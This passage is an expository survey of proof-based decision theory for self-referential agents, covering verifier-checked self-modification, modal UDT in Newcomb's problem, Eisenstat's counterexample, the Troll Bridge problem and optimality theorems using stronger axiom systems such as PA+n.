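A meliorizer with a different kind of proof appeared the following year. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents that may rewrite their own code. Their agent makes an observation o and chooses an action a. It has a fallback policy, which specifies a default action f for this observation, and two further parts:

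- The suggester, which may be intelligent but which the designers don't fully trust, proposes an action a together with a formal proof.
- The verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes a. If it is invalid, or if the suggester offers nothing, the agent takes f.

The sentence that the suggester has to prove, called the target theorem, is

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f),

where EU is a function that gives the expected utility of each action after each observation. The agent need not be able to compute EU. It only needs a definition of the function in the language of set theory. If everything the proof system proves is true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, by the standard of EU.

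The target theorem contains no "if I take this action". EU(o, f) is the value of a function, and it stays the same whether or not the agent takes f. A proof that the agent will not take the fallback therefore implies nothing about the fallback's value, so the argument that misled the meliorizer does not apply. Fallenstein and Soares do not present this design as a solution to the 5-and-10 problem, which they never mention.

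The single comparison also requires less knowledge. In the running example, suppose EU assigns −100 to C and either 10 or 8 to S, depending on whether PA is consistent. If C is the fallback, PA can prove that S is at least as good as C without proving which value S has. If S is the fallback, a sound system can't prove that C is at least as good as S, because that is false. The agent therefore takes S for certain when S is the fallback, but when C is the fallback it takes S only if the suggester produces both S and the proof. Like a satisficer, the agent may accept an improvement that isn't the best one available.

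All this depends on having EU, a function from actions to utilities. The proof-based agents of the earlier sections used conditionals because an agent that is part of its environment is not given such a function. Fallenstein and Soares assume the function, which "contains essentially all of our agent's model of the environment". Specifying it means deciding what would happen if the agent took actions that it will not take.

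*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) shows one way to supply it. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Soares defines EU(o, a) as the expected utility given the observation o and the operation do(A := a), which sets the agent's action A to a from outside, whatever its program would have returned. For the banknotes, setting the action to "take the 10" gives 10 even in the graph of an agent that always takes the 5. The method is less attractive in Newcomb's problem, because setting the action from outside doesn't change the prediction in the usual graph, so taking both boxes always looks better by a thousand dollars.

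### Fallbacks that are hard to improve on

Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as a first fallback policy, since it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. The suggester must then find something useful to do. To install a successor, the agent must prove, among other things, that the successor's fallback policy does at least as well as the agent's own. Soares extends this to cases where the installation may fail, for example because of cosmic rays. The comparison must then include what the agent can expect after a failure.

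The agent must also trust the proofs that its successor will act on, and Löb's theorem makes this difficult because a consistent system can't prove its own soundness. In the paper's example of too much trust, an agent wants someone to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. Its fallback is to press the button now. If it does nothing instead, the same program faces the same choice at the next step. An agent that trusted its later self could argue that the later self will either press the button or have a proof that it will be pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. It would reason the same way at every step and never press the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

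An agent that uses the standard set theory ZFC can't make the argument, because it can't assume that whatever ZFC proves is true. It finds no justification for waiting, so it falls back to pressing the button. The missing proof helps here only because the designer chose that fallback.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the opposite difficulty. It rewrites itself when it can prove that rewriting is better than not rewriting, so its fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. It can't prove that any action is strictly better than this fallback, because it can't rule out that its proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent machine might accept any policy, even an optimal one, if the suggester offered a proof that uses the inconsistency. World 0 is again the obstacle, this time because the fallback might be optimal there.

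### A predictor that searches for proofs

Defaults play no part in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The predictor, usually called Omega, runs the agent. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows that the payoff of each action can therefore be proved in PA from the universe's source code. One-boxing means taking only the closed box, and two-boxing means taking both boxes. Let A be the statement "the agent one-boxes". The closed box contains the million exactly when A is true. In a variant of the problem, the box contains the million exactly when PA proves A, which is written □A.

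Fallenstein and Soares programmed modal UDT in Haskell in February 2015, extending a program that Mihály Bárász and Herreshoff had written to find out which modal agents cooperate with each other. When they ran it on this version of Newcomb's problem, modal UDT took its default action, whatever that was. This contradicted a result they had earlier proved on a whiteboard, so they rechecked the proof, found a mistake, and then proved by hand that the program's result was correct. The new proof was useful because they had written the code quickly and warned that they could not vouch for it.

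We can check the result world by world. The four outcomes are 1,001,000 for two-boxing with a full box, 1,000,000 for one-boxing with a full box, 1,000 for two-boxing with an empty box, and 0 for one-boxing with an empty box. At each world, the box is full if the agent one-boxes at all lower worlds. We assume the agent tests one-boxing first.

| World | Search stops at | Choice | Closed box | Utility |
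|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing → 1,001,000 | one-boxing | full | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing → 1,001,000 | two-boxing | full | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | two-boxing → 1,001,000 | two-boxing | empty | 1,000 |
| 3 | one-boxing → 1,000,000 | one-boxing | empty | 0 |
| 4 and above | no proof | default | empty | 0 or 1,000 |

At world 1 the agent takes both boxes and gets the extra thousand, because it one-boxes at every lower world and Omega therefore fills the box. Since the agent two-boxes at world 1, Omega leaves the box empty at world 2 and every higher world. By world 4 each action has led to two different utilities, so the agent can no longer prove that either action leads to a particular utility, and it takes its default action. If the default is one-boxing, the agent one-boxes, but PA does not prove that it does, so the box is empty and the agent gets nothing. It gets 1,000 if the default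 is two-boxing.

The result depends on the order of the actions. If the agent tests two-boxing first, it two-boxes at worlds 0 and 1, getting 1,001,000 and then 1,000. At world 2 it one-boxes, which it has not done at any lower world, and gets 0. At world 3, "one-boxing yields 0" is the only sentence on the agent's list that has held at every lower world. The agent acts on a proof of this sentence at world 3 and every higher world, so it gets the worst outcome and never reaches its default action.

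A lower-bound search avoids both results. Two-boxing yields at least 1,000 at every world, whether or not the box is full, and PA can prove this. The agent therefore two-boxes and gets 1,000 in either order, without using a default. This is better than 0 but far less than the million a program that simply one-boxes would get.

Giving Omega more axioms does not always let it predict what modal UDT does. One can add to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, then the axiom that the resulting system is consistent, and so on. According to *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, even a hundred such steps are not always enough.

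A satisficer with a threshold of 1,000,000 can do better here than either descending search if it tests one-boxing first. At world 0 it one-boxes, the box is full, and it gets exactly 1,000,000. "One-boxing yields at least 1,000,000" is therefore still provable at world 1, so the agent one-boxes and finds the box full there too, and the same happens at every higher world. PA thus proves that the agent one-boxes, and Omega fills the box. Modal UDT misses the million because it first tries for 1,001,000. The satisficer's success depends on the order in which it tests the actions. If it tests two-boxing first, it two-boxes at worlds 0 and 1, then one-boxes with an empty box at world 2. From world 3 on, it finds no proof that either action yields at least 1,000,000, so its default action determines whether it gets 1,000 or 0.

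## When the proof of a catastrophe misleads the agent

In the running example, C really is a catastrophe, and an agent takes C only when it can't prove enough about S. The opposite mistake is also possible. PA may prove that an action leads to the worst outcome even though a program that simply took this action would get the best one.

Sam Eisenstat gives an example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. Action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if I take action 1, utility is 10", and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so a program that always returned action 1 would get 10.

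At world 0 the agent finds its proof, takes action 1 and gets 0, because PA is inconsistent there. "If I take action 1, utility is 10" is therefore false at world 0, so at every higher world the agent finds no proof, takes action 2 and gets 5. "If I take action 1, utility is 0" is true at world 0, and it is also true at every higher world because the agent doesn't take action 1 there, so PA proves it.

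The spurious proof in the 5-and-10 problem came with a proof that the agent would not take the 10. Here PA can't prove that the agent won't take action 1, because the agent takes it at world 0. The earlier argument against spurious proofs assumed that PA can prove the genuine outcome of every action, but in this universe the only outcome PA proves for action 1 is the wrong one.

### Short proofs and real consequences

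Eisenstat was answering a conjecture of Scott Garrabrant about logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if a deterministic program returned something other than its actual output. Roughly, the conjecture says that if PA has a much shorter proof of X→Y than of X→¬Y, then Y is a legitimate consequence of X. This is appealing in the banknote example, where "If I take the 10, utility is 10" follows almost immediately from the universe's code, whereas a proof that taking the 10 yields 0 has to use facts about the agent's own behaviour.

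In Eisenstat's universe, PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and does not prove that it yields anything else. The conjecture then implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. Eisenstat finds both claims intuitively wrong. He argues that even someone unsure what would happen should be surprised by a theory that gives the less plausible answer with certainty.

He also criticizes how the proof works. The proof adds to PA the assumption that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. In this extended theory, PA must be consistent, since otherwise the agent would get 0. The agent takes action 1, so its search succeeded and PA proves "if I take action 1, utility is 10". PA can verify this proof, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. PA therefore proves the added assumption, so adding it can't have made PA inconsistent. The extended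 theory has proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the assumption and so proves that action 1 yields 0.

The proof goes from the action back to the successful search that led to it. Eisenstat calls this causally backwards, because the search causes the action. To find what would happen if a variable in a causal graph had a different value, we cut the arrows into it and follow only the arrows out of it. The proof follows an arrow we would have cut, and Eisenstat notes that logic has no good equivalent of cutting.

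The conjecture also fails when PA can prove the opposite claim. Eisenstat shows this by limiting the agent to proofs up to some length n. Tracing the agent's computation then gives a PA proof that it returns action 2, and "if I take action 1, utility is 10" follows vacuously. This proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. The proof that action 1 yields 0 is much shorter for large n, since its length grows only with the logarithm of n. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to revive the conjecture with a related measure, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too, according to an update to the post.

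### The troll under the bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* retells Eisenstat's result as a story. An agent can cross a bridge or stay on its side. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. In the version for PA, crossing yields −10 if PA is inconsistent and 10 otherwise, and staying yields 0. The possible utilities have the same order as in Eisenstat's universe, with the safe action's utility in the middle, so modal UDT treats the two problems alike.

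Demski uses the version of modal UDT that collects all the proofs before choosing, and shows that PA proves crossing yields −10. His argument follows, with one step filled in and two assumptions swapped. It takes place entirely inside PA.

1. Assume that PA proves "if I cross, utility is −10".
2. Assume also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0.
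4. PA therefore proves two different utilities for crossing, and hence that the agent does not cross.
5. So PA is inconsistent.
6. The troll blows up the bridge, and utility is −10.
7. Dropping the assumption that the agent crosses, we get "if I cross, utility is −10". So if PA proves this sentence, it is true.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the sentence without any assumption.

The original proof first assumes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem while that assumption is still in place. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. The order of assumptions used above avoids this problem.

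Line 3 describes when the agent crosses. It holds because PA proves from the universe's code that staying yields 0, so the search always ends at the level of 0 or earlier. The agent therefore never crosses by default or because of a proof that crossing yields −10.

Line 5 needs more support, since a proof that the agent does not cross is not itself a contradiction. Another commenter under *Troll Bridge* supplied the missing argument. If PA proves that the agent does not cross, it also proves "if I cross, utility is 10", and it proves that this sentence is provable. But a proof of this sentence makes the agent cross, so PA also proves that the agent crosses, which is a contradiction. This argument works only if the agent tests crossing before staying, because otherwise a proof of "if I cross, utility is 10" might not be enough to make it cross.

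### An agent that stays and an agent that crosses

The table follows the exact descending search in both orders, with 10, 0 and −10 as the possible utilities.

| World | Crossing first: search stops at | Choice and utility | Staying first: search stops at | Choice and utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cross → U = 10 | cross, −10 | stay → U = 10 | stay, 0 |
| 1 | stay → U = 10 | stay, 0 | cross → U = 10 | cross, 10 |
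| 2 and above | stay → U = 0 | stay, 0 | cross → U = 10 | cross, 10 |

If the agent tests crossing first, it crosses only at world 0, where the bridge explodes. PA proves that crossing yields −10, as in the Löbian proof, and in reality the agent stays and gets 0. If it tests staying first, it crosses at world 1 and every higher world, and in reality it gets 10.

The Löbian proof fails at world 1 for the agent that tests staying first. The agent stayed at world 0, so at world 1 every sentence about what happens if it crosses counts as proved, including "utility is −10" and "utility is 10". The agent acts on the second and crosses. Lines 1 to 4 of the proof are true at world 1, but line 5 is false because PA is consistent there. The agent crosses because PA proves that it won't, which makes PA unsound but not inconsistent. The bridge therefore holds, and from world 2 on, PA no longer proves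 that crossing yields −10.

The commenter's argument for line 5 also fails. This agent acts on a proof that crossing yields 10 only if PA does not prove that staying yields 10. To prove that the agent will cross, PA would have to prove that there is a sentence it doesn't prove, which would amount to proving its own consistency.

The two agents draw opposite conclusions from supposing that they cross. For the agent that tests crossing first, PA proves that it crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. For the agent that tests staying first, PA proves that it crosses if and only if PA is consistent.

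In *Troll Bridge*, Demski concedes that a proof-based agent can't be expected to cross a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own logic, which it can't prove. However, the agent that tests staying first does cross, and it has a valid proof that crossing yields 10. It only needs to prove that PA is consistent if it crosses, which is weaker than proving that PA is consistent.

Two commenters came close to this point. Stuart objected that the Löbian argument depends on the agent's last line and would fail if crossing were the default. This makes no difference for modal UDT, because its search never reaches the default. Stuart then proposed a descending search that is effectively modal UDT, and thought it would avoid the Löbian proof and choose to stay, whatever the order of the actions. Demski replied that the proof still works, with an argument meant to cover any order, and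 Stuart agreed.

The argument has a gap when the agent tests staying first. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not cross. Demski reasons that PA must then also prove that staying yields 10, since nothing else would keep the agent from crossing. But it follows only that PA proves that such a proof exists. At world 1, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so it proves that every sentence has a proof, even though many have none.

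### A troll to match the agent

Demski answers objections about the agent's code more generally. The troll is supposed to punish crossing for a dumb reason, so if we change the agent, we can change the troll to match. For example, he suggests a troll that also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses by default.

The same kind of change to the problem makes the agent fail whichever action it tests first. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA proves that the agent doesn't cross. An agent that tests staying first again stays at world 0 and crosses at world 1, but now the bridge explodes at world 1 too. From world 2 on, PA no longer proves that crossing yields 10, but it does prove that staying yields 0, so the agent stays. An agent that tests crossing first crosses at world 0, gets −10, and stays at every higher world. Both agents prove that crossing yields −10,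 and both get 0 in reality. A program that always crossed would get 10, since PA would never prove that it doesn't cross.

Fallenstein had described a universe of this kind, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* mentions that he too had pointed to a counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture. Testing the safe action first therefore does not always protect the agent against such proofs.

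Searching for lower bounds doesn't help either. Unlike S in the running example, crossing can turn out worse than the alternative, so PA proves no useful lower bound. A lower-bound search therefore makes the same choices as the exact search against either troll.

### Is it a mistake to stay?

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski criticizes the agent that stays for being certain that the bridge would explode, when it should be unsure. The agent reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent, and its proof of the disaster is circular, since crossing is bad only because the agent can prove that it is bad.

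Demski compares this with the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, but smoking is harmless. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. It appears to recommend not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, the inconsistency of PA plays the role of the lesion. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he is generally dissatisfied with how the original is set up.

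Gurkenglas commented on *Troll Bridge* that the reasoning sounds sane when reworded: if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved that it is consistent, so it is inconsistent and the bridge explodes. Demski granted that this is not obviously pathological. But it contains the same hidden step as the Löbian proof. A proof that crossing yields 10 becomes a proof of consistency only if PA also proves that the agent crosses. If the agent tests staying first, PA need not prove that it crosses, and at world 1 PA does not prove it.

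Demski answered with a chess example in which a player sees a way to sacrifice the queen and force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so the sacrifice must be a mistake. Demski thinks one should work out the consequences of a move before treating it as a sign of incompetence. Gurkenglas replied that someone whose skill varies from day to day may be right to avoid moves that look especially good to bad players. Demski conceded this but maintained that the inference is unreasonable if the move looks bad only because one expects to play badly after it.

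Another commenter defended the agent, saying it is right about what kind of agent it is. Anyone who knew its source code and saw it step onto the bridge could correctly infer that PA is inconsistent. The commenter added that the agent is looking for certainty and isn't at fault if there is none. A different commenter accepted the inference for an outside observer but denied that the agent should use it while deciding, when only the effects of its action matter. Demski agreed and said this was the problem he had in mind.

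Someone then asked whether a ban on reasoning from an action back to its causes would forbid too much. Suppose the bridge is safe if and only if PA proves it is safe. An agent could argue that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge is safe, so the bridge is safe and it should cross. This seems unobjectionable. The reply was that the agent does not need this argument. "The bridge is safe" is a Henkin sentence, so the agent can prove it directly by Löb's theorem, without mentioning its own actions.

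The commenters also disagreed about what counts as a dumb reason. One proposed that the troll should punish any crossing that provably leads to a bad outcome, and argued that almost no agent could then cross. Demski objected that this assumes provable consequences are the right way to judge an action. In his view, a decision theory's supporters should agree that the reason is dumb. He reports under *Troll Bridge* that supporters of proof-based decision theory don't agree, and think it makes perfect sense for the agent to believe that it controls the consistency of PA. They therefore consider the problem unfair. Demski regards this as the crux of the dispute.

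The calculations for the two orders count somewhat against the supporters. Both agents use the same logic and face the same troll, yet PA proves that the bridge would explode if one of them crossed and that the other would cross safely. It's hard to see how the order in which an agent tests its actions could change its control over arithmetic. Each proof is correct about its agent, but that doesn't make it a good guide to what the agent should do.

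### Agents that could take the risk

Modal UDT stays because it finds no proof that any action yields more than 0, and it never uses the proof that crossing yields −10. That proof does harm an agent that weighs probabilities, and Demski considers this the more serious case.

His probabilistic agent gives probability 0 to everything that PA refutes. It follows a version of the chicken rule: it crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, and stays if it gives staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if the two are tied. If the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, the troll blows up the bridge.

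Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10 and the agent crosses anyway. The agent is certain of what PA proves, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't be crossing to maximize expected utility, so it must be following the chicken rule, and the bridge explodes. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent stays. Changing the order of the two chicken tests does not help, because this troll punishes the use of the rule, not the inconsistency of PA.

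The size of the loss doesn't affect the agent's choice. Demski notes that the agent would still stay if an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. With a loss that small, someone who put the chance of an explosion at 99 percent would expect about 0.1 from crossing and would cross. Demski's agent doesn't make this calculation, because the proof has already raised the chance it gives an explosion to 100 percent. It is hard to defend the agent by saying that it was looking for certainty, since it was built to act without it.

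Demski's agents need the chicken rule, in some form, to keep out spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 kind, but the rule also gives the troll an opportunity to punish them. Demski argues that random exploration, in which a learning agent occasionally tries an action regardless of its expected value, has the same weakness, because a troll can punish exploratory crossings. He says that an agent based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before they are proved, could cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the Löbian proof, but the post omits the proof of this.

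One commenter doubted that the argument applies to agents with limited time, since such an agent can find only finitely many proofs and Löb's theorem is about PA as a whole. Demski cited a version of the theorem for bounded proof searches from Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and added that one would need some further assumptions.

### Ignoring the proof without ignoring logic

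One commenter suggested that the agent could disregard such proofs by no longer thinking about the bridge, or by undoing its reasoning after finding the proof. Demski replied under *Troll Bridge* that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other conclusions had become reliable. An agent that undoes its reasoning must also do something different the second time, and the reason for the difference may reveal what it was supposed to forget.

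A ban on all self-fulfilling proofs would be too strict, because some lead to good outcomes such as cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Löb's theorem to show that a program can cooperate with a copy of itself if it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. The claim that the copy cooperates is true only if the search for its proof succeeds, so the proof is self-fulfilling. The results are machine-checked in Lean.

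In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021), Demski also rejects making the agent's beliefs follow logic less strictly. Doing so can block the Löbian proof, but following logic more strictly again would then improve the agent's beliefs and worsen its decisions, and he sees no principled reason to stop halfway. He would instead block the step from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "the agent does not cross". The agent keeps a separate estimate of what each action would lead to, which it does not compute from what it can prove.

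Suppose this estimate is 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Even if we assume that PA proves crossing yields −10, the estimate stays at 10, so the agent crosses for a good reason and the bridge holds. Since the assumption no longer leads to an explosion, we can't use Löb's theorem to prove that crossing yields −10. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the same remedy and emphasizes that the agent never has to defy a proof, because its commitment to do so if necessary ensures that no such proof exists.

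Calculating world by world gives the same result. With the original troll, this agent crosses at every world, getting −10 at world 0 and 10 at all the others. PA therefore proves neither that crossing yields −10 nor that it yields 10. The agent does get 10 in reality, but it acts on an estimate that PA can't prove, which modal UDT does only when it reaches its default.

Demski argues that if an agent's estimates differ from what it expects conditional on taking each action, one can construct a series of bets on which it is sure to lose money. Eisenstat had favoured giving agents much more freedom in their estimates, but came to accept this argument. Demski therefore wants the estimates to match the conditional expectations in real situations and to differ only in hypothetical ones, such as the assumption at the start of the Löbian proof. He hopes agents can learn such estimates from experience,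 for example by crossing many similar bridges, but says he has not yet constructed a theory that achieves this.

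## How strong the proof system must be

In the running example, the exact search takes C when it tests S first, because the utility of S depends on the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove. A natural remedy is to give the agent more axioms. Fallenstein proved that for every problem in a large class, some true axiom lets modal UDT get the best possible outcome, but no single axiom works for all of them.

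### Searching with an extra axiom

Let PA+φ be PA with the sentence φ added as an axiom. By the deduction theorem, PA+φ proves X exactly when PA proves φ→X. If φ is a closed modal formula, we can therefore write "PA+φ proves X" as □(φ→X), without adding a new symbol to provability logic. To add several axioms, we join them with "and".

□(φ→X) holds at a world if X holds at every lower world where φ is true, so the agent in effect ignores the worlds where φ is false. The agent's formula is the earlier one for modal UDT, with □(φ→(Aᵢ→Uⱼ)) in place of □(Aᵢ→Uⱼ).

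The axioms that matter most here are consistency statements. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses a tower of systems built by adding them. PA+1 is PA with the axiom Con(PA), PA+2 also has the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row, the extra axioms of PA+n amount to ¬□ⁿ⊥. This formula fails at worlds 0 to n−1 and holds from world n on, so an agent that searches in PA+n ignores the first n worlds.

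Suppose the exact descending search uses PA+1 in the running example, again testing S before C. At world 0 every sentence counts as proved, so the agent takes S and gets 8. At world 1 the only lower world is world 0, which the agent ignores, so every sentence counts as proved again. The agent takes S again but now gets 10. "S yields 10" is therefore true at world 1, and it remains provable at every later world.

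| World | Search in PA | Search in PA+1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S, 8 | S, 8 |
| 1 | C, −100 | S, 10 |
| 2 | S, 10 | S, 10 |
| 3 and above | C, −100 | S, 10 |

One extra axiom is enough here, but a small change to the problem makes it insufficient. Suppose S yields 8 if PA+1 is inconsistent and 10 otherwise. Like PA, PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. The agent that uses PA+1 now makes the choices in the "Search in PA" column one world late. It takes S at worlds 0 and 1, C at world 2, S at world 3, and C from then on. An agent needs PA+2 to take S in reality.

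### Problems that depend only on the action

Fallenstein's theorem covers problems in which, as in Benson-Tilsen's behavioural universes, the outcome depends only on the action taken. To state this precisely, let P be a decision problem, that is, a universe with a slot for an agent, and let A and B be two agents. Write A↔B for "A and B take the same action" and P(A)↔P(B) for "A and B get the same outcome". The problem is provably extensional if GL proves

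(A↔B) → (P(A)↔P(B)).

This need not hold for every problem. GL allows us to replace a formula with another, even inside a box, only if GL proves that the two are equivalent, and it isn't enough that both are true.

Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching Omega is not extensional. One program always takes only the closed box. Another takes only the closed box if PA is consistent, and both boxes otherwise. Both programs in fact take only the closed box, but PA proves this only of the first, so Omega fills the box for the first program and leaves it empty for the second.

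A problem is provably extensional whenever the agent's action never occurs inside a box in the definition of the universe. The running example meets this condition. It contains the formula □⊥, but that formula is about PA and doesn't mention the agent. The ordinary Newcomb's problem and Troll Bridge also meet the condition.

### The optimality theorem

In a provably extensional problem, each action has one true outcome, and every agent that takes the action gets it. We can find this outcome by looking at a program that always takes the action. Since every agent takes some action, no agent can do better than the best of these outcomes.

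By the theorem, every provably extensional problem has a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT, searching in PA+φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get. Fallenstein's φ lists, for each action, the true outcome for a program that always takes that action. In the running example, always taking S yields 10 and always taking C yields −100. PA can already prove the second statement, and the first is equivalent to Con(PA), so φ amounts to the axiom added above.

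Let b be the best true outcome of any action, and let a be the action that leads to b, or the first one the agent tests if there are several. To prove the theorem, we must show that the search reaches the sentence "if I take a, I get b" and stops there.

The agent can prove this sentence by reasoning in PA+φ. If the agent takes a, it does the same as the program that always takes a. Because the problem is provably extensional, the two get the same outcome, which is b by φ.

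**The agent can't prove any sentence that it tests earlier.** If it could, let the first such sentence be "if I take c, I get d". By the soundness argument for descending search, the agent would take c and get d. Since b is the best outcome that any agent can get, d can't be better than b. So d must be b, and c must come before a in the list of actions. That contradicts the choice of a as the first action that leads to b.

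The first half of the proof uses extensionality, and the second half requires φ to be true. A false axiom can mislead the agent, as □⊥ did in the earlier banknote example.

By the theorem, every fair problem has some φ that works, but φ can depend on the problem. The problem therefore has to be chosen before the agent is built, and the theorem doesn't establish that a single sufficiently strong agent handles every fair problem.

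### A problem built to defeat the agent

For any agent design, someone can write a provably extensional problem on which it does worse than a trivial program. The LessWrong user drnickbone gave the argument in words, and Fallenstein, who calls these problems "evil", turned it into a theorem about provability logic.

A decision problem designed against modal UDT with plain PA can have two actions, left and right, and two utilities, 10 and 5. Modal UDT tests left first. The universe contains a copy of modal UDT's program and compares the copy's action in this same universe with the actual agent's action. The utility is 5 if the actions match and 10 if they differ.

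We first work out what the copy does. When modal UDT itself faces the problem, it always matches its copy, so the universe pays 5 at every world. At world 0 every sentence counts as proved, and modal UDT goes left. At world 1, "left yields 10" no longer counts as proved, but "right yields 10" still does because modal UDT didn't go right at world 0, so it goes right. From world 2 on, neither sentence counts as proved, but the next one, "left yields 5", is true at every world, so modal UDT goes left.

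The copy thus goes right at world 1 and left everywhere else. This lets us write the universe without the copy. Left yields 10 at world 1 and 5 at every other world, and right yields 5 at world 1 and 10 at every other world. In reality, a program that always goes right therefore gets 10, while modal UDT goes left and gets 5.

| World | Left yields | Right yields | Agent with PA | Agent with PA+1 |
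|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | left, 5 | left, 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | right, 5 | left, 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | left, 5 | left, 5 |
| 3 and above | 5 | 10 | left, 5 | right, 10 |

The last column shows that an agent with PA+1 gets 10 in this universe. But that agent has its own evil problem, where world 2 is the exceptional world, and there it goes left and gets 5. The same construction works against any agent described by a fully modalized formula, whatever its axioms and search order, provided there are at least two actions and two possible outcomes. The problem is always provably extensional because the actual agent's action never occurs inside a box. The agent gets the second-best outcome, and any program that takes a different action gets the best.

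A commenter on problems of this kind doubted that they show a flaw in the agent. In his example, a rival does better only because it is allowed to think for strictly longer, and the losing agent could do just as well if it were told what the rival decides. The objection also fits the evil problem. A program that always goes right needs no thought, but choosing it over the program that always goes left requires knowing what modal UDT does. Still, the problem shows that a fixed set of axioms has limits even when the universe applies the same rules to every agent.

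### Copying a successful rival

The list of true outcomes is a strong axiom, since it contains the solution to the problem. Fallenstein's *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* weakens this requirement, following a suggestion from a commenter named Paul. The result covers any rival decision theory that provability logic can describe. If φ is true and PA+φ proves which action the rival takes in a provably extensional problem and which outcome it gets, then modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, does at least as well as the rival.

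Suppose PA+φ proves that the rival takes action r and gets outcome s. If modal UDT takes r, it does the same as the rival, so by extensionality it gets s. PA+φ therefore proves "if I take r, I get s". The search stops at this sentence or an earlier one, and since the system is sound, the agent gets an outcome at least as good as s.

The original theorem follows if the rival is the program that always takes the best action. PA already proves what this program does, so φ only has to state the outcome the program gets. With a thousand actions, the new axiom needs only one outcome instead of the thousand listed in the original. In the evil problem above, "a program that always goes right gets 10" is enough to make modal UDT go right.

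### Consistency statements are enough

Even this axiom is tailored to the decision problem. According to a comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein and Herreshoff simplified the requirement further, so that the agent needs only a consistency statement ¬□ⁿ⊥ with a large enough n, which contains no information about actions or payoffs.

The simplification relies on the fact that for every closed modal formula X, there is some n such that PA+n proves X or its negation. The comment calls this an unpublished folk theorem, but a later note adds that the logician George Boolos had proved it in print. The theorem is different from the decidability of GL, which *A primer on provability logic* describes. Decidability concerns only what GL proves, not what is true in arithmetic.

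At all sufficiently high worlds, a closed formula has the same truth value as in arithmetic. If its truth value stays the same from world n onward, PA+n proves the formula or its negation, whichever is true. Fallenstein's list of true outcomes is a closed formula, so some PA+n proves it, and the optimality theorem then applies to the agent that searches for proofs in PA+n.

If the formulas for the payoffs of the individual actions contain k different boxed formulas in total, PA+k is always enough. Each box can change at most once, so there are at most k changes, and every payoff is fixed from world k on. In the running example the only boxed formula is □⊥, so k is 1. In the version where S depends on the consistency of PA+1, the boxed formulas are □⊥ and □□⊥, so k is 2. k is only an upper bound on the n needed. The evil problem for the PA agent also contains these two formulas, but PA+1 was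 enough there.

According to the same comment thread, Fallenstein checked that the result also holds for agents that use the chicken rule instead of a descending search. If n is large enough, PA+n proves the true outcome of every action, and the chicken rule keeps it from proving any other, as in Slepnev's second lemma. The agent therefore takes the action with the best true outcome.

For each problem some axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ is enough, but the required n still depends on the problem. One could try to avoid choosing n by adding all these axioms at once, which gives a system called PA+ω. It proves every true closed modal formula, so an agent that searched in PA+ω would get the best outcome in every provably extensional problem that provability logic can express. This doesn't contradict the theorem about evil problems, because no single modal formula describes such an agent, and its own evil problem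 would have to refer to proofs in PA+ω. Barasz and colleagues give the consistency of PA+ω as an example of a statement that no PA+n can decide. If S yielded 10 or 8 depending on this statement, an agent searching in PA+n could not determine which, however large n was.

### A troll that checks a stronger system

In Troll Bridge, the agent that tests crossing first will stay and get 0, although crossing would yield 10. The problem is provably extensional and contains one boxed formula, □⊥, so PA+1 should be enough.

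If the agent uses PA+1 and the troll still checks whether PA is consistent, the agent ignores world 0, the only world where the bridge explodes. It crosses at every world and gets 10 in reality.

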